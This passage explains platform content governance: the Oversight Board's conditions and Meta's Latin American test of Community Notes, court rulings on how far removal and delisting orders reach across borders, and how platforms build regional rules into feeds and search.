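The Oversight Board neither endorsed nor opposed a global expansion. It recommended that Meta consider seven conditions in each country before launching notes there.

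| Condition in the country | What could go wrong | The Board's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Repressive government and weak civil society | Officials identify and punish contributors | Leave out of the initial rollout until Meta shows that its privacy protections withstand attack |
| Crisis or long-running conflict | Armed groups manipulate ratings, or notes incite violence | Do not introduce notes |
| High-risk election | Misleading notes appear, or corrections come too late | Do not launch before or during a major election if safeguards are inadequate |
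| History of coordinated disinformation | Organised accounts fake agreement | Leave out at first, until tests show that safeguards work |
| Persistent obstacles to internet access | Contributors represent only part of the population | Leave out |
| Languages Meta cannot support | Some groups get few notes, or understand "helpful" differently | Delay |
| Social divisions that do not fit one axis | Majority groups agree on notes that harm a minority | Use extreme caution and begin in countries similar to those already tested |

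Some of these conditions can be reasons both for and against the plan. Cubalex, an organisation that commented on it, prompted the Board to consider how notes might help people in repressive countries challenge official accounts, as long as they remained anonymous. Meta says it stores contributors' identities separately from their user profiles. The Board couldn't tell from Meta's description whether that would be enough, so it asked for adversarial testing and a clear policy on police requests for data.

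The Board gave more weight to harm that notes might help cause, such as the police arresting someone for writing one, than to harm they might fail to prevent, such as a false rumour spreading for two days before a note appears. It said Meta should not launch notes where risks of the first kind were serious until the company had shown that it could control them. The Board set no numerical weights, and either one severe problem or several moderate ones could justify leaving a country out.

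This distinction makes sense when notes supplement fact-checking, but it is less convincing when they replace it. Suppose fact-checkers in a country label 1,000 false posts a week, each within a day. If Meta dismisses the fact-checkers and notes reach only 300 of those posts, the other 700 go unlabelled because of Meta's decision. The Board told Meta to take the presence of fact-checkers into account, partly because note contributors often cite their work. It should also have counted any protection lost by ending fact-checking as a harm caused by the change.

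The lack of numerical weights is easier to defend. Meta had given the Board some figures from the United States in confidence, but not the detailed data that outsiders would need to judge the system, so any weights would have looked more precise than the evidence allowed. Without weights, though, two careful people could apply the seven factors to the same country and reach different decisions, which makes it important for Meta to publish its reasoning.

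### The Latin American test

The Board's advice does not bind Meta. In a response updated in June 2026, the company said it was implementing the recommendation "in part". Meta acknowledged the Board's view that direct harms deserve more weight, and said its criteria might include a risk matrix. It intended to update the Board as the expansion developed, but did not commit to leaving out any particular country or to publishing its criteria.

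On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, from Mexico to Argentina. People there can sign up as contributors, but the notes will not be public during the test, and fact-checkers will continue to work. Once Meta is confident that the system works well, it will consider publishing notes in these countries and moving away from fact-checking. *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026) reports that Meta has given no timetable. The article carries a report by AFP, a news agency that is one of Meta's fact-checking partners.

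Meta left out Brazil, its largest market in the region. Brazil's October election may have been a factor. Language can't be the whole reason, because notes already work in Portuguese, but it could be a problem in some countries Meta did include. Many Paraguayans, for instance, speak Guaraní, which is not among the six languages notes support.

The Oversight Board (2026) replied the next day that the risk factors "certainly exist in some of the countries" in the test, without naming them. Nicaragua, whose government has shut down thousands of civil society groups, is an obvious candidate. Hiding the notes protects readers during the test, but it does not protect a contributor in Nicaragua if the authorities identify her. The Board had not yet received the first report it had requested on Meta's criteria. It also urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking.

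Fact-checkers in the region had already made a similar request in December 2025, when LatamChequea (2025) recommended that Meta keep its fact-checking programme and test notes only as a complement, with limits on where they could appear and on which topics. Fact-checkers have a financial interest in this question, but their proposal would also let Meta compare the two systems before giving one up.

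### What the American results show

The American programme has grown quickly. By September 2025 contributors had written about 15,000 notes, and Meta had published roughly 900 of them (about 6%). A year later the company counted more than 50,000 notes and 1.4 million contributors. It says it now labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under American fact-checking.

*Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares the 50,000 notes with the more than 49 million pieces of content that carried fact-checking labels in the EU in 2025, but the two figures count different things. Under the European programme, software can apply one fact-check to many copies of the same claim. Mündges writes that each copy of a post needs a new note, but Meta says it adds notes to identical or nearly identical posts in the same app if enough contributors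 agree. The 50,000 notes may therefore appear on many more than 50,000 posts. Figures for the old American programme over a similar period would allow a fairer comparison, but Mündges knew of none.

The number of notes is also a poor measure of whether they reach the claims that matter. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) looked at Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a corrective note, compared with 20.5% on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York. Meta replied that its programme was newer than X's and needed time. AFP chose which posts to check, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many false posts go uncorrected overall, but it is good evidence that notes and fact-checkers cover different claims.

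The midterm elections were the first nationwide test of Meta's Community Notes in the United States. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 published notes from the month before the vote and used an AI model to sort them. About a quarter concerned American politics. Some corrected politicians, but many offered opinions or needless context. He had to collect the notes himself because Meta had not yet published the detailed data it had promised the Board.

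As Mündges points out, Meta hasn't said what result would lead it to keep fact-checkers in any of the 16 countries. Meta could use the test to set a standard, because both systems are running at once. For every post that a Mexican or Peruvian fact-checker rates false, it could record whether contributors agreed on a note, how long they took and which language they used. It could commit in advance to keeping fact-checkers wherever notes would have missed most of those posts or arrived much later. The notes in the test aren't public, so Meta can't learn how readers would respond to them, but it can measure their coverage and speed.

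Launching notes country by country also leaves some readers without corrections to false posts from abroad. Notes appear only in countries where Meta has fully launched them, though they can be attached to posts from anywhere. If an American publisher posts a false claim about a vaccine, readers in Ohio may see a note, but readers in Mexico won't. A Mexican fact-checker may not label the post either. Mündges reports that Meta discourages fact-checkers from labelling posts by publishers in other countries. Meta could fix this by letting fact-checkers rate any false claim spreading in their own country, wherever it came from.

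In the EU, Meta would also have to consider the disinformation code, which covers Facebook and Instagram and became part of the DSA's legal framework in July 2025. Independent auditors now check each year whether companies keep their commitments under the code. Jahangir reports that Meta had said a few months earlier that it would review its European fact-checking commitments in light of changes such as Community Notes. European fact-checkers argue that notes would not reduce risk as much as the programme they replaced. If Meta switches to notes in the EU, it will need evidence from European countries, since the American results are weak evidence of how well notes would work in Slovak or Maltese.

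## Deciding how far a removal or delisting order reaches

A company can choose the scope of its own rules, but it has less choice when a court or regulator orders it to remove a particular item. Such an order may have extraterritorial effect, meaning it changes what people in other countries can see or say. The company has to work out which countries the order covers and whether the issuing body had the power to cover them.

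### When an order arrives

Suppose the Toronto video company gets an email from a Portuguese authority about a video that calls a mayor a thief. The company should first confirm who sent the email, because anyone can copy a letterhead. Then it needs to find the law that lets this authority order the removal of this kind of content. Officials in the EU can also report a video as illegal, as any member of the public can, but a report, unlike an order, leaves the decision to the company.

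Article 9 of the DSA is a useful guide to what an order should contain. The authority must cite a legal basis, explain why the content is illegal, identify itself, give enough information to find the item (such as its exact web address), and explain how to challenge the order. The power to order a removal has to come from other EU or national law, not from Article 9. The company must tell the authority whether and when it acted, and must inform the uploader. If the Portuguese email gives no legal basis or reasons, the company can fairly ask for them before it does anything permanent.

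The company then has to determine the order's scope. An order might cover Portugal, the EU or the world, and it might apply to one upload, every identical copy, or any video with much the same message. It might require the company to delete the material or only to block access to it. The company should take the narrowest action that satisfies all of these terms. If the order is to make one video inaccessible in Portugal, geoblocking it there is enough, and closing the uploader's account would go too far.

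If the order says only "remove", the company should ask the authority which territory it covers. If the authority means everywhere, the company can comply or ask a court to narrow the order. Quietly doing less than the order requires is risky, as X found in British Columbia.

The company may also remove the video worldwide under its own rules, but only if it would have done so after an ordinary user's complaint. Otherwise the mayor gets a worldwide removal that no Portuguese court ordered.

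### Google v. CNIL and the geography of delisting

The best-known dispute about territory concerns the "right to be forgotten". In 2014 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), held that people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name, even if the page is lawful and stays online. The public's interest in the information can outweigh the request, for instance if the person has a role in public life.

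In May 2015 CNIL, the French data protection regulator, ordered Google to apply every successful delisting request to all its domains, including google.com. Google delisted links only on its domains for EU countries. It later offered to hide them from anyone searching from the requester's country, whichever domain they used. CNIL rejected that too, and in March 2016 it fined Google €100,000. Google appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how widely EU law required a search engine to delist links.

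Suppose a surgeon in Lyon wins the delisting of a newspaper story about a malpractice complaint. The table shows who could still find it by searching for his name.

| Where Google hides the link | Patient in Lyon on google.fr | Patient in Lyon on google.com | Patient in Lyon on google.com, with a VPN set to New York | Patient in Geneva on google.ch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its EU domains | Hidden | Visible | Visible | Visible |
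| For searches from the EU, on any domain | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| For all searches worldwide | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

Delisting by domain is very easy to get round, since the patient can use another of the search engine's addresses. Delisting by location prevents this, but a patient in Geneva who is thinking of crossing the border for an operation can still find the story by searching for the surgeon. Worldwide delisting would remove that result for her too, and for readers in countries that have no right to be forgotten. Under all three methods, someone who searches for the hospital instead of the surgeon may still find the story.

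By the time the court ruled in 2019, the domain a user typed mattered much less. Google had told the judges that it now sent users to the version of its search engine for their apparent location.

The CJEU accepted much of CNIL's argument, including that a link seen abroad can harm someone in the EU, that worldwide delisting would fully achieve the law's aim, and that EU legislators could require it. But many countries don't recognise a right to delisting or would balance it differently against freedom of information, and the court found nothing in the law's wording to show that legislators meant to impose the European balance on them. EU law has procedures for national regulators to reach a joint decision within the EU, but none for weighing the interests of readers elsewhere.

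Google therefore had to delist links across the EU but not beyond it. It also had to prevent, or at least "seriously discourage", people in the EU from finding those links by searching for the person's name. The judges acknowledged that the public's interest in a story may differ between countries, even within the EU.

Near the end of the judgment, the court added that EU law doesn't prohibit worldwide delisting. A national authority can order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information by its own country's standards. European Law Blog's *Google v CNIL Case C-507/17* (2019) argues that this passage appears to cancel out Google's victory. That is probably too strong, because CNIL had wanted worldwide delisting for every successful request, whereas an authority now has to justify it case by case. In March 2020 the Conseil d'État annulled Google's fine, partly because CNIL had not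 done that weighing.

### Google v. Equustek and the American reply

In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court upheld a worldwide delisting order against Google. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a former distributor, Datalink, of using its trade secrets to make a competing product. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and went on selling online. Google removed hundreds of Datalink's pages from its Canadian results, but Datalink moved its products to new pages, and most of its buyers were outside Canada. A court in British Columbia then ordered Google to delist Datalink's websites everywhere.

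Keller's post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society summarises why the Supreme Court agreed. The judges saw little threat to free expression in a dispute about intellectual property, and expected other countries' laws to lead to much the same result. They didn't think Equustek should have to sue in every country. They also left open the possibility that Canadian courts might change the order if Google could show that obeying it would mean breaking another country's law.

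Google asked a federal court in California to block enforcement of the order in the United States. The court did so, ruling that Section 230 protected Google. Google then cited that ruling in asking the British Columbia court to change the order. The court refused and left the worldwide order in place, because American law allowed Google to keep the links but did not require it to.

The American ruling therefore helped Google less than it might seem. Keller, who worked on an earlier stage of the case for Google, writes that such orders get their force from the issuing country's power to seize a company's assets there, arrest its staff or cut off its service. In her experience, an American ruling matters only if the company can use it in another proceeding, which Google tried and failed to do.

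### Insults on Facebook, and the DSA's general rule

*Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019) concerned political speech. A Facebook user had called Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, a leading Austrian Green politician, a "corrupt oaf" and a "traitor". An Austrian court ordered Facebook to take the post down, and Facebook blocked it in Austria. Austria's Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether EU law allowed an order to apply worldwide and to cover copies that other people had posted.

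The CJEU held that the e-commerce directive, the DSA's predecessor, did not prohibit a worldwide order. Austrian and international law would determine whether an Austrian court could issue one. The CJEU also allowed orders against identical posts, and against posts with essentially the same message if the platform can recognise them without making its own legal assessment.

An order that combined both extensions could even remove a German newspaper's post that quoted the insult in a report on the case. Keller points out that the original words would be legal in many countries, including some in Europe. As far as she knows, the Austrian courts never issued a worldwide order in this case, though they may have done so in an unrelated copyright dispute.

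The two 2019 judgments left national authorities a lot of freedom, and the DSA has since set a default. Article 9 requires an authority to limit an order's territorial scope to what is strictly necessary for its purpose. Recital 36 adds that in cross-border cases an order should in principle take effect only in the member state that issued it. The order against the video of the mayor rests on Portuguese law, so it should normally cover only Portugal.

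The recital makes an exception for content that is illegal directly under EU law, such as terrorist propaganda. A 2021 EU regulation lets national authorities order a company to remove such propaganda, or block it in every member state, within an hour. The exception explains why an order might cover the whole EU, but it gives no reason for an order to reach beyond the EU.

The exception for cases where the rights at stake require a wider scope is looser, although the authority must consider other countries' interests. If the video is damaging the mayor's business in Spain, she could ask for an order that covers Spain too. The authority would then have to explain why Portuguese defamation law should decide what Spaniards can watch. The exception's weakness is that the authority that wants the wider order is also the first to judge whether it is needed, so a company may have to contest it in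 a national court.

### The stabbing video in Australia

On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon at a church in New South Wales. The next day the eSafety Commissioner ordered X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 posts containing an 11-second video of the attack. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing*, Meta and Reddit took down the posts she had identified on their services altogether. X instead geoblocked the 65 posts in Australia.

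The commissioner objected that many Australians use VPNs and could still watch the video. On 22 April she won a temporary order requiring X to hide the posts from all its users, at a hearing where X's lawyer had only just received the papers. Three weeks later, after hearing X's side, the same judge refused to extend the order.

The first part of the judge's reasoning in the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024) favoured the commissioner. Australia's Online Safety Act defines removal as making material inaccessible to users in Australia. The judge took this to mean everyone physically in the country, including people with VPNs, so geoblocking alone did not achieve removal. But X had to take only reasonable steps towards removal, and whether a step is reasonable depends on its expense, its technical difficulty, the time available and the effect on other people's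 interests.

The judge had no doubt that X could have justified deleting the posts. Other platforms had done so, and deleting them would not have broken American law. The issue was whether Australia could reasonably require X to delete them. If it could, an Australian official would be deciding what people all over the world could see on social media. The judge thought this would clash with the "comity of nations", the principle that each state respects other states' authority over their own territory. Parliament could override that principle only by clearly saying so, and it hadn't.

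He also doubted that a worldwide order would work. Experts on American law agreed that no US court would enforce it, and people could still find the video on other platforms.

The decision is a limited precedent because it concerned a temporary order and the judge had little time to research the law's history. The commissioner then dropped the case, according to a headline linked in The Conversation's *Elon Musk says he won a battle for free speech in court*, so the court never gave a final interpretation.

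### The intimate image in British Columbia

The newest line of cases began in March 2025, when British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered X to remove and delete an intimate image of a woman identified in its decisions as TR. Someone had altered a picture of TR, who is transgender, to put her head on a masculine body, according to CP24's *Elon Musk’s X platform handed $100K penalty in landmark B.C. intimate images* (2025). X hid the image from users in Canada. It could not geoblock a single province, so even its narrowest option affected people outside British Columbia.

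In September 2025 Eric Regehr, vice-chair of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, imposed the maximum penalty of C$100,000 on X. In *Re X Corp* (2025), he explained that the province's law expressly let him order deletion. He had no power to decide whether the constitution allowed a province to legislate for the rest of the world, so he had to presume that it did. He did not rely on *Equustek*, because that order came from the courts' general powers rather than from a statute. In his view, X had received a clear order to delete the image and had done less than the order required. X regularly deleted posts that broke its own rules, and it gave him no reason for treating this one differently.

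CANTECH Law's *X challenges global ‘blocking order’* (2025) reported that X asked a court to review the decision. Meanwhile, TR applied for a second penalty of C$100,000 because the image was still on X.

On 2 November 2026 Regehr turned her down. *X can't be ordered to delete intimate image from platform* (Steacy, 2026) reports that X had submitted much more evidence than before, including an expert's opinion that the image was legal in the United States. Regehr found that X had still not met the strict terms of the order, but that it had made "every reasonable effort" by geoblocking. He accepted that enforcing a provincial law worldwide would offend comity.

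*B.C. tribunal rules X can't be fined for not deleting intimate image* (The Canadian Press, 2026) quotes him describing a court's view that such an order would "govern a foreign corporation's operations in a foreign country". He is probably referring to the Australian case, in which the judge gave almost the same reason.

The Canadian Press reports that Regehr reversed the first penalty, but Steacy reports that he refused an additional one and that no court has published a decision on X's challenge to the first. Steacy's version better fits the application Regehr had to decide, so the first penalty probably stands until the court rules.

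Under the new decision, a company that geoblocks an image in Canada has a good defence against a penalty from this tribunal, even if the order was to "delete" the image. The decision does not overturn *Equustek*, a Supreme Court ruling on the powers of courts. The pending court review of the first penalty could carry more weight than either tribunal decision.

X might have avoided that penalty if it had explained itself in 2025. Regehr called it "unfortunate" that the company had not made its full case the first time. X wanted TR to pay its legal fees of about US$119,000, which was more than the penalty she was asking for. Regehr refused, partly because such an order could deter other victims from bringing cases.

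TR also has to keep searching for new copies of the image, because various accounts keep posting it and X geoblocks each copy only after she reports it. A tribunal with the power to do so could order X to detect identical copies and hide them in Canada automatically, much as the CJEU allows in Europe. This would spare TR much of the searching without affecting what anyone outside Canada can see.

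### What has moved the courts

The table sets out the main considerations on each side.

| Case | Towards a worldwide order | Against one | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Equustek*, 2017 | Removal in Canada had failed; most sales were abroad; other countries' laws seemed likely to agree | Google's American speech and immunity arguments | Worldwide delisting |
| *Google v. CNIL*, 2019 | Links seen abroad can harm people in the EU | Many countries don't recognise the right; EU legislators had not clearly extended it | Delisting across the EU; national authorities may go further |
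| *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, 2019 | EU law did not prohibit it | The insult was political and legal in many countries | Worldwide order permitted, but apparently never issued |
| *eSafety v. X*, 2024 | Australians with VPNs could still watch | The law required only reasonable steps; no US court would enforce the order | Geoblocking was enough |
| *Re X Corp*, 2025 | The statute provided for deletion; X gave no reason for doing less | X's argument that provincial law stops at the border | Penalty for not deleting |
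| The second British Columbia decision, 2026 | The image was still visible abroad | Comity; evidence that the image was legal in the US | No further penalty |

The evidence a company submits can matter as much as the type of content. The same official reached opposite decisions about the same image before and after X submitted evidence of American law. Courts also seem more willing to order worldwide removal if a narrower measure has already failed and the dispute doesn't appear to be about speech. They are more reluctant if the content is lawful where most of its audience lives, or if the legislature used vague words such as "reasonable".

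Judges have used comity to ask different questions, so it does not settle how far an order should reach. In *Equustek* the Canadian courts asked whether obeying the order would force Google to break another country's law. Few laws require platforms to keep content up, so almost any removal order would pass that test, including a Thai order against insults to the king. The Australian judge asked which government should normally decide what people in a given country can see. Almost every worldwide order fails that test unless the legislature has clearly authorised it. Deleting the stabbing video would have broken no American law, so a court applying the Canadian test would have found no conflict, whereas the Australian judge found a fundamental one.

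A better test would be whether the countries whose readers lose the content would probably restrict it too. The Canadian Supreme Court came close to this when it reasoned that other countries would treat Datalink's conduct in much the same way. This test makes a worldwide order against stolen trade secrets easier to defend than one against calling a politician an oaf.

### Copying, and the people a geoblock leaves exposed

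The main objection to worldwide orders is that other states will copy them. If a tribunal in British Columbia can order an image deleted worldwide, it is hard to explain why a court in a more repressive country can't do the same to a news report. The Australian judge mentioned this fear, and the risk that some regimes would abuse such a power, but he treated it as a policy question and decided the case on the words of the law. Keller thinks worldwide orders are rare mostly because courts don't want speech in their own countries regulated by foreign courts.

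Some courts have issued removal or delisting orders that apply worldwide. Several platforms have reportedly received such orders from Brazil, often over content related to former president Jair Bolsonaro, and Keller agrees with critics who find the procedure irregular. A lower Brazilian court also issued one against Google at an airline's request, in a defamation case that Keller finds dubious. Some lower courts in India have issued worldwide orders too, though these may since have gone to appeal.

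None of this proves that Brazil or India copied Canada, and a government determined to censor doesn't need a precedent. But a company that obeys one country's worldwide order will find it harder to argue that such orders are wrong in principle. Courts may also copy restraint, as the British Columbia tribunal seems to have done when it changed its mind.

People outside the country that issues an order also rarely get a hearing. An Australian case was a partial exception. In May 2024, according to an opinion piece in Scoop, the judge made orders about the participation of two American free-speech groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression.

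The reply to the copying objection is that local blocking leaves victims exposed. A geoblock always misses some local viewers, but TR's larger problem was viewers elsewhere. The Civil Resolution Tribunal said in 2025 that part of the harm is knowing that people might see the image, and most of the world's population still could. Regehr wrote at the time that geofencing was "really not a solution at all". Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, condemned X's court challenge in a 2025 B.C. government statement, and CFNR reported her view that partial blocking falls short of the protection survivors need. Regehr's 2026 decision gave more weight to other countries' authority but did not reduce the harm to victims.

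The reply is stronger for some kinds of content than others. Australia's rule against the stabbing video depended on whether the footage would offend reasonable adults, so it mainly protected viewers, and a geoblock protects most viewers in Australia. An intimate image harms the person in it wherever the viewer is. That harm is a good reason to consider a worldwide order, but it isn't enough on its own, because a king or a politician could make the same complaint about an insult. A worldwide order should also be limited to material that most of the affected countries would restrict, and to cases where a narrower measure has failed or is clearly inadequate.

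TR's case is difficult under this test because X's expert said the altered image was legal in the United States. A victim whose unaltered image appears on an American platform has a stronger case, because the Take It Down Act requires the platform to remove it. If she can use that law from Canada, it may help her more than a Canadian order would, and it would avoid the objection that a foreign court was telling an American company what to publish.

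## Building regional rules into feeds and search

A platform can apply a regional rule only as precisely as its software allows, which is why X could not limit its geoblock to British Columbia. The software has to estimate each user's location, look up the rules for that place and apply them at the right points in the feed or search results. The company should also tell the people affected and keep a record.

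### Estimating where a user is

*Regional Considerations*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, identifies four kinds of evidence that platforms rely on, all of which can mislead.

| Evidence | How it works | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | The platform matches the address of the internet connection to a country | A VPN substitutes an address in another country |
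| GPS | The phone reports its coordinates | The user can refuse permission |
| The user's own statement | She picks a home country in her settings | She may have moved, or may lie |
| Behaviour | The platform infers a country from what she posts and watches | Emigrants often follow the news from home |

These signals often conflict. If the woman from Lagos visits Lisbon, her GPS points to Portugal and her settings to Nigeria. A geoblock should usually depend on where she is now, as the Australian judge assumed when he read "users in Australia" to mean everyone physically there. But a rule about who may hold an account should depend on where the user lives. Otherwise a Portuguese 15-year-old could lose his account during a holiday in Sydney. A platform therefore needs to store each user's current country and home country separately.

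Even a small rate of location errors can wrongly block many people when a country has a much larger neighbour. Suppose a service has 600,000 users in one country and 80 million across the border, and it mistakenly places 0.1% of the 80 million in the smaller country. A geoblock that catches 96% of local users would correctly hide a post from 576,000 people, but also from 80,000 neighbours who are entitled to see it, so about one in eight blocked users would be in the wrong country. If the rule applied in the larger country instead, the same 0.1% error would affect only 600 people across the border.

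The platform also needs a default for users whose location it can't determine. It could reasonably show them the video about the Portuguese mayor, since few of them are likely to be in Portugal. But a single view of an intimate image can do serious harm, so it would be safer to hide the image until the platform has better evidence of where the user is.

### Blocking viewers and restricting posters

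TSPA's guide distinguishes view blocking, in which anyone may post an item but users in one place can't see it, from user blocking, in which users in one place can't do something that people elsewhere can. Blocking users from posting can affect audiences in other countries even when the platform applies the block in only one. Suppose Turkey wants a politician's posts hidden from Turkish users. If the platform uses a view block, users in Germany can still see the posts. If it instead stops him from posting while he is in Turkey, users in Germany lose his posts too, although no German rule requires it.

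User blocking makes more sense when the rule concerns conduct. During an election, a platform might refuse political advertisements from buyers in the country that is voting. But this would miss foreign buyers who target the same voters, so the platform would probably need a view block as well. In October 2023, TikTok used both the video's origin and the viewer's location when it stopped recommending videos from Israel and Palestine to viewers in the EU.

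### The rule table

Engineers can keep regional rules in a table that the software consults whenever it assembles a feed or a page of results. The Toronto company's table might begin like this:

| Rule | Whose location counts | Countries | Action | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible threats | Nobody's | All | Remove | Everywhere |
| Video calling the mayor a thief | Viewer's | Portugal | Geoblock | Feed, search and direct links |
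| Casino promotion | Viewer's | Those where online gambling is illegal | Geoblock | Feed, search and direct links |
| Self-harm content, for children | Viewer's | United Kingdom | Filter out | Feed |
| Political advertisements | Buyer's and viewer's | A country holding an election | Refuse | Advertising, until voting ends |
| Unverified opinion polls | Viewer's | A country holding an election | Demote | Feed and search, until voting ends |

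When a user in Lisbon opens the app, the software already has labels for each candidate video, such as "gambling" or "threat". It finds the rules that match those labels and the user's country, and applies the strictest action. A legal duty to keep content up needs its own rule, which overrides the company's bans but not another legal duty. If two legal duties conflict in the same country, the software should pass the case to a lawyer.

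Each row also needs a legal basis, a start date, an end date and a person responsible for it. Without an end date, an election rule can stay in force after the election. If nobody is responsible for the list of countries where gambling is illegal, it will become outdated as laws change.

The order in which staff check the rules can determine how widely a restriction applies. Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law* describes a review that begins with the company's own policies. If an item breaks them and Meta removes it globally, the review ends. Meta considers local law and human rights only for items it has not removed in this first step.

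Meta's *Case studies* describes an August 2026 request from Saudi authorities to restrict 183 accounts, pages and profiles over material that included satire, political speech and reporting on regional conflicts. Meta removed 92 items worldwide for breaking its Community Standards and restricted the other 91 only in Saudi Arabia. The 92 may all have broken Meta's rules, but Meta would have caught fewer of them if no official had sent a list. A company could check whether government requests bias its enforcement by reviewing a random sample of similar accounts that no government had reported and comparing the removal rates.

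### Before ranking, after ranking, or both

A feed can drop forbidden items before it scores them. If the Portuguese casino rule removes 100 of 1,700 candidate videos at this stage, the ranking model has fewer videos to score and can still fill the user's feed from the other 1,600. If the filter runs only after the system has picked the 50 best videos, and ten of them promote casinos, the system must find replacements or show a shorter feed.

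A geoblock still needs a final check whenever someone tries to load an item. A moderator may label a video after the system has ranked it, or a user may land in another country with yesterday's feed stored on their phone. Users may also open a link from a friend, which skips the feed.

A platform can demote a post during scoring, for example by multiplying its score by 0.5 for viewers in one country and leaving it unchanged elsewhere. The effect on the post's audience depends on the scores of competing posts, so the same demotion might leave it near the top of the feed on a quiet day and drop it far down on a busy one. A regulator that asks for "a 50% demotion" should therefore specify whether it means half the score or half the views.

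Demoting an item in one country can also lower its ranking in others. Many ranking systems use an item's past engagement to predict how the next viewer will respond. If a platform hides a clip in a country that would have supplied 40% of its likes, and the model uses total likes, the clip may be scored as less popular everywhere. Engineers can reduce this effect by using likes per view or by leaving the restricted country out of the calculation. Anyone checking which countries a demotion affects should ask how the platform handles these signals, because a list of the countries where it applies won't reveal the problem.

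A rule also has to specify which parts of the service it covers. In August 2026 Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security told Meta to adjust the algorithms of Threads, its text-based social network, to limit the spread of posts about a 2025 traffic incident. Meta found that the posts did not break its Community Standards or qualify for demotion under its guidelines. It kept certain topics out of the Trending Now list in Vietnam but left the posts in people's feeds and in search. This restriction was much narrower than the ministry wanted, and it shows that a platform can alter one ranked list in one country. It also gives other governments a precedent for demanding the same.

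### Notices and logs

On X, a viewer who finds a withheld post sees one of two messages. One means that a legal demand, such as a court order, compelled X to withhold the post. The other means that X withheld it under local law after a report through its support channels. X also promises to email the author a notice and a copy of the request, unless the law forbids it. The author can appeal against a legal demand by replying to that email, or against a local-law report through the help centre.

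This model works well for posts that people look up directly, but it doesn't work well in a feed because a filter that drops a post before ranking leaves no place for a message. The platform would have to show the man in Lisbon a general notice, for instance that it removed some items from his feed this week under Portuguese law, with a link to the rules. Trending topics are also difficult because a topic has no single author to notify.

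For each restriction, a log should record the item, the version of the rule, the country the platform inferred and the evidence for it, the action taken, the part of the service affected and the time. If a government request started the review, the log should link to it even when the company applies its own rules. In the Saudi case, such a link would let an auditor find the 92 global removals that began with an official's list. Daily totals by country, plus a small sample with the users' names removed, would usually be enough to find mistakes, so the company doesn't need to keep a permanent record of who was blocked.

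X has also published some of the underlying demands. Its *Legal Demands* report from about 2020 counted 18 countries where it had used its withholding tool and described sending copies of orders to Lumen, a public database of takedown requests. Outsiders could then compare an order with X's response. X's reports from that period also listed content it had "un-withheld", which is useful because expired orders are easy to forget.

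### Four degrees of separation

Companies can separate their regional services to different degrees. The table lists four real arrangements, ordered from least to most separation in who runs the service.

| Arrangement | What differs by place | What remains shared |
|---|---|---|
| X's withheld posts | Whether users in one country can see an item | Written rules, ranking and staff |
| Regional terms and enforcement | Written terms, or the violations that software looks for | Most of the software and the network |
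| Bluesky's country labels | Labels that the official app must apply | The network and the underlying posts |
| TikTok in the United States | The operating company, its moderators and the data used for retraining | The licensed algorithm, some commercial operations and the worldwide pool of videos |

X has the simplest tool, which restricts an account in one country and keeps it visible elsewhere. X used it in May 2025, when Turkey's telecommunications authority ordered it to restrict the account of Istanbul's detained mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu. X complied in Turkey but challenged the order in court. In a statement quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative American group, X said it strongly disagreed with the order and was publishing both the order and its legal filing. The mayor's followers in Istanbul still lost access to his account while the case was pending.

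Regional terms go further because the written rules, or the effort put into enforcing them, differ by region. Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to platforms' terms, noted on 27 January 2026 that X had focused its automated enforcement in Britain on child protection. The same ban on harassment might then depend more on user reports in Britain than in Ireland. But the archive tracks published text, so this is evidence of what X told users about its enforcement, not of what its software caught.

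Bluesky, a social network that lets other companies build apps for it, uses services called labellers to tag posts and accounts. Each app controls whether content with a given tag is hidden. The Fediverse Report's *Bluesky, censorship and country-based moderation* (2025) describes how Bluesky hid accounts from users in Turkey in April 2025 after a government order. Bluesky also had active country labellers for Germany, Brazil and Russia. The official app uses the user's IP address to identify their country and switches on that country's labeller, which the user can't switch off.

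Other apps on the same network don't have to apply these labels. Several of their developers said they wouldn't worry about country labels until Apple raised the possibility of removing their apps from its App Store, according to an article quoted in the forum thread *Government censorship comes to Bluesky, but not its third-party apps...yet*. A contributor there pointed out that Bluesky applies the labels of whichever country a VPN exits in, so a German whose VPN exits in Turkey can't see posts that are legal where he lives. Bluesky's design keeps the original posts available to anyone who uses another app, but it also gives governments a reason to pressure app stores.

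### TikTok's American service

TikTok has gone furthest in building regional rules into its feed. In 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance, its Chinese parent company, to give up the American service or face a ban. On 22 January 2026, after several delays, a new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the American app. ByteDance kept 19.9% of it, while the software company Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and MGX, each took 15%.

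| Function | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance owns it and licenses it to the venture, which retrains, tests and updates it on US user data |
| American moderation rules and decisions | The venture |
| Storage of American users' data | The venture, on Oracle's servers |
| Shopping, advertising, marketing and links with the global app | ByteDance's American subsidiaries |

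The venture's authority over moderation is the clearest part of the deal, while it is much harder to establish who controls the ranking. In a company statement, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture claims the power to decide "trust and safety policies and moderation", and Fortune (2026) describes the same division of control.

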